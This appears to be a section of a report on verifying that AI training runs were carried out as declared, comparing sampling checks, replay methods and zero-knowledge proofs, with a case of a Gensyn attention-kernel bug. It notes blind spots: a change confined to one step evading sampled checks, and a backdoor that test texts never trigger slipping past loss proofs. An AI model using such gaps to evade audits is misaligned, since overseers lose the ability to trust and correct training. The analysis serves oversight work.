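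Checking a random sample of entries keeps the proofs practical. If at least 1% of the entries in an array are wrong, 4,605 samples miss all of them with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, but if only one entry in a million is wrong, the samples miss the errors more than 99% of the time. The suggested plan for a run of 100,000 steps has about 10,600 checks, most of them on a single operation, so a change confined to one step would probably go undetected. The plan is better suited to showing that a developer stayed below a legal limit on total computation, because exceeding the limit substantially would affect many steps.

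Fully proving one training step of Llama 405B would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working prototype is three years away. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's whole backward pass in ordinary floating point. The design does not cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, so it excludes much of today's training. The cost estimate also assumes that each addition rounds to the nearest number, but NVIDIA's tensor cores truncate the low bits, so every type of GPU would need its own rules.

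| Method | What the developer reveals | Added cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay, Donaghy and colleagues | data, code and checkpoints | 5.2–6.8 times as long as PyTorch | 1.6 billion parameters, full pretraining |
| Recorded rounding, Srivastava and colleagues | the same, plus rounding choices | 1.2–1.4 times as long | 117 million parameters |
| Two trainers and a referee, Arun and colleagues | model design, data and starting weights | two runs, each 1.7–2.3 times as long on A100s | 1 billion for training, 8 billion for fine-tuning |
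| Existing zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning | hashes and agreed facts | about 250 seconds per step | 13 billion parameters, one step |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | hashes, number of layers and rough size | estimated 2–10% of training cost | none |

### A faithful run of the wrong program

All these methods test whether the developer ran the stated program, not whether the program was correct, so they will miss a bug that repeats exactly.

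Gensyn found such a bug in an earlier attempt to train its own model. The attention kernel's backward pass returned zero for every query gradient. A scaling parameter elsewhere in the attention layers grew steadily to compensate, and after about 116 billion tokens the gradient norm began to creep upward. The team traced the problem to the kernel and fixed it before the released run. If Gensyn had published the faulty run, every auditor would have computed the same zeros and obtained the same hashes.

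The other methods have the same limit. If two companies both run code with the gradient-accumulation bug, their results will agree, and the referee will have no dispute to settle. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that their protocol proves only that a run followed its declared procedure and doesn't measure the model's loss on new text. An extension to reinforcement learning would accept a reversed reward or a grader that reads the model's reasoning, as long as the declared code worked that way.

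Secrecy makes this worse, because an auditor who sees only a hash of the training specification cannot check it for mistakes. A separate proof about the finished model can help a little. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a secret model's loss on a given set of texts, however the model was trained. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations it covered took 131 seconds. Such a proof could expose a bug that made the model clearly worse, but probably not a backdoor that those texts never trigger.

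Finding the error in the program itself still requires an independent reference. If the code and checkpoints are published, an outsider can compute one training step with a separate implementation and check that the gradients match within a tolerance. This check would have exposed Gensyn's zeros at once. If the developer keeps the code secret, the auditor should ask it to run this comparison and include the results in the audit.
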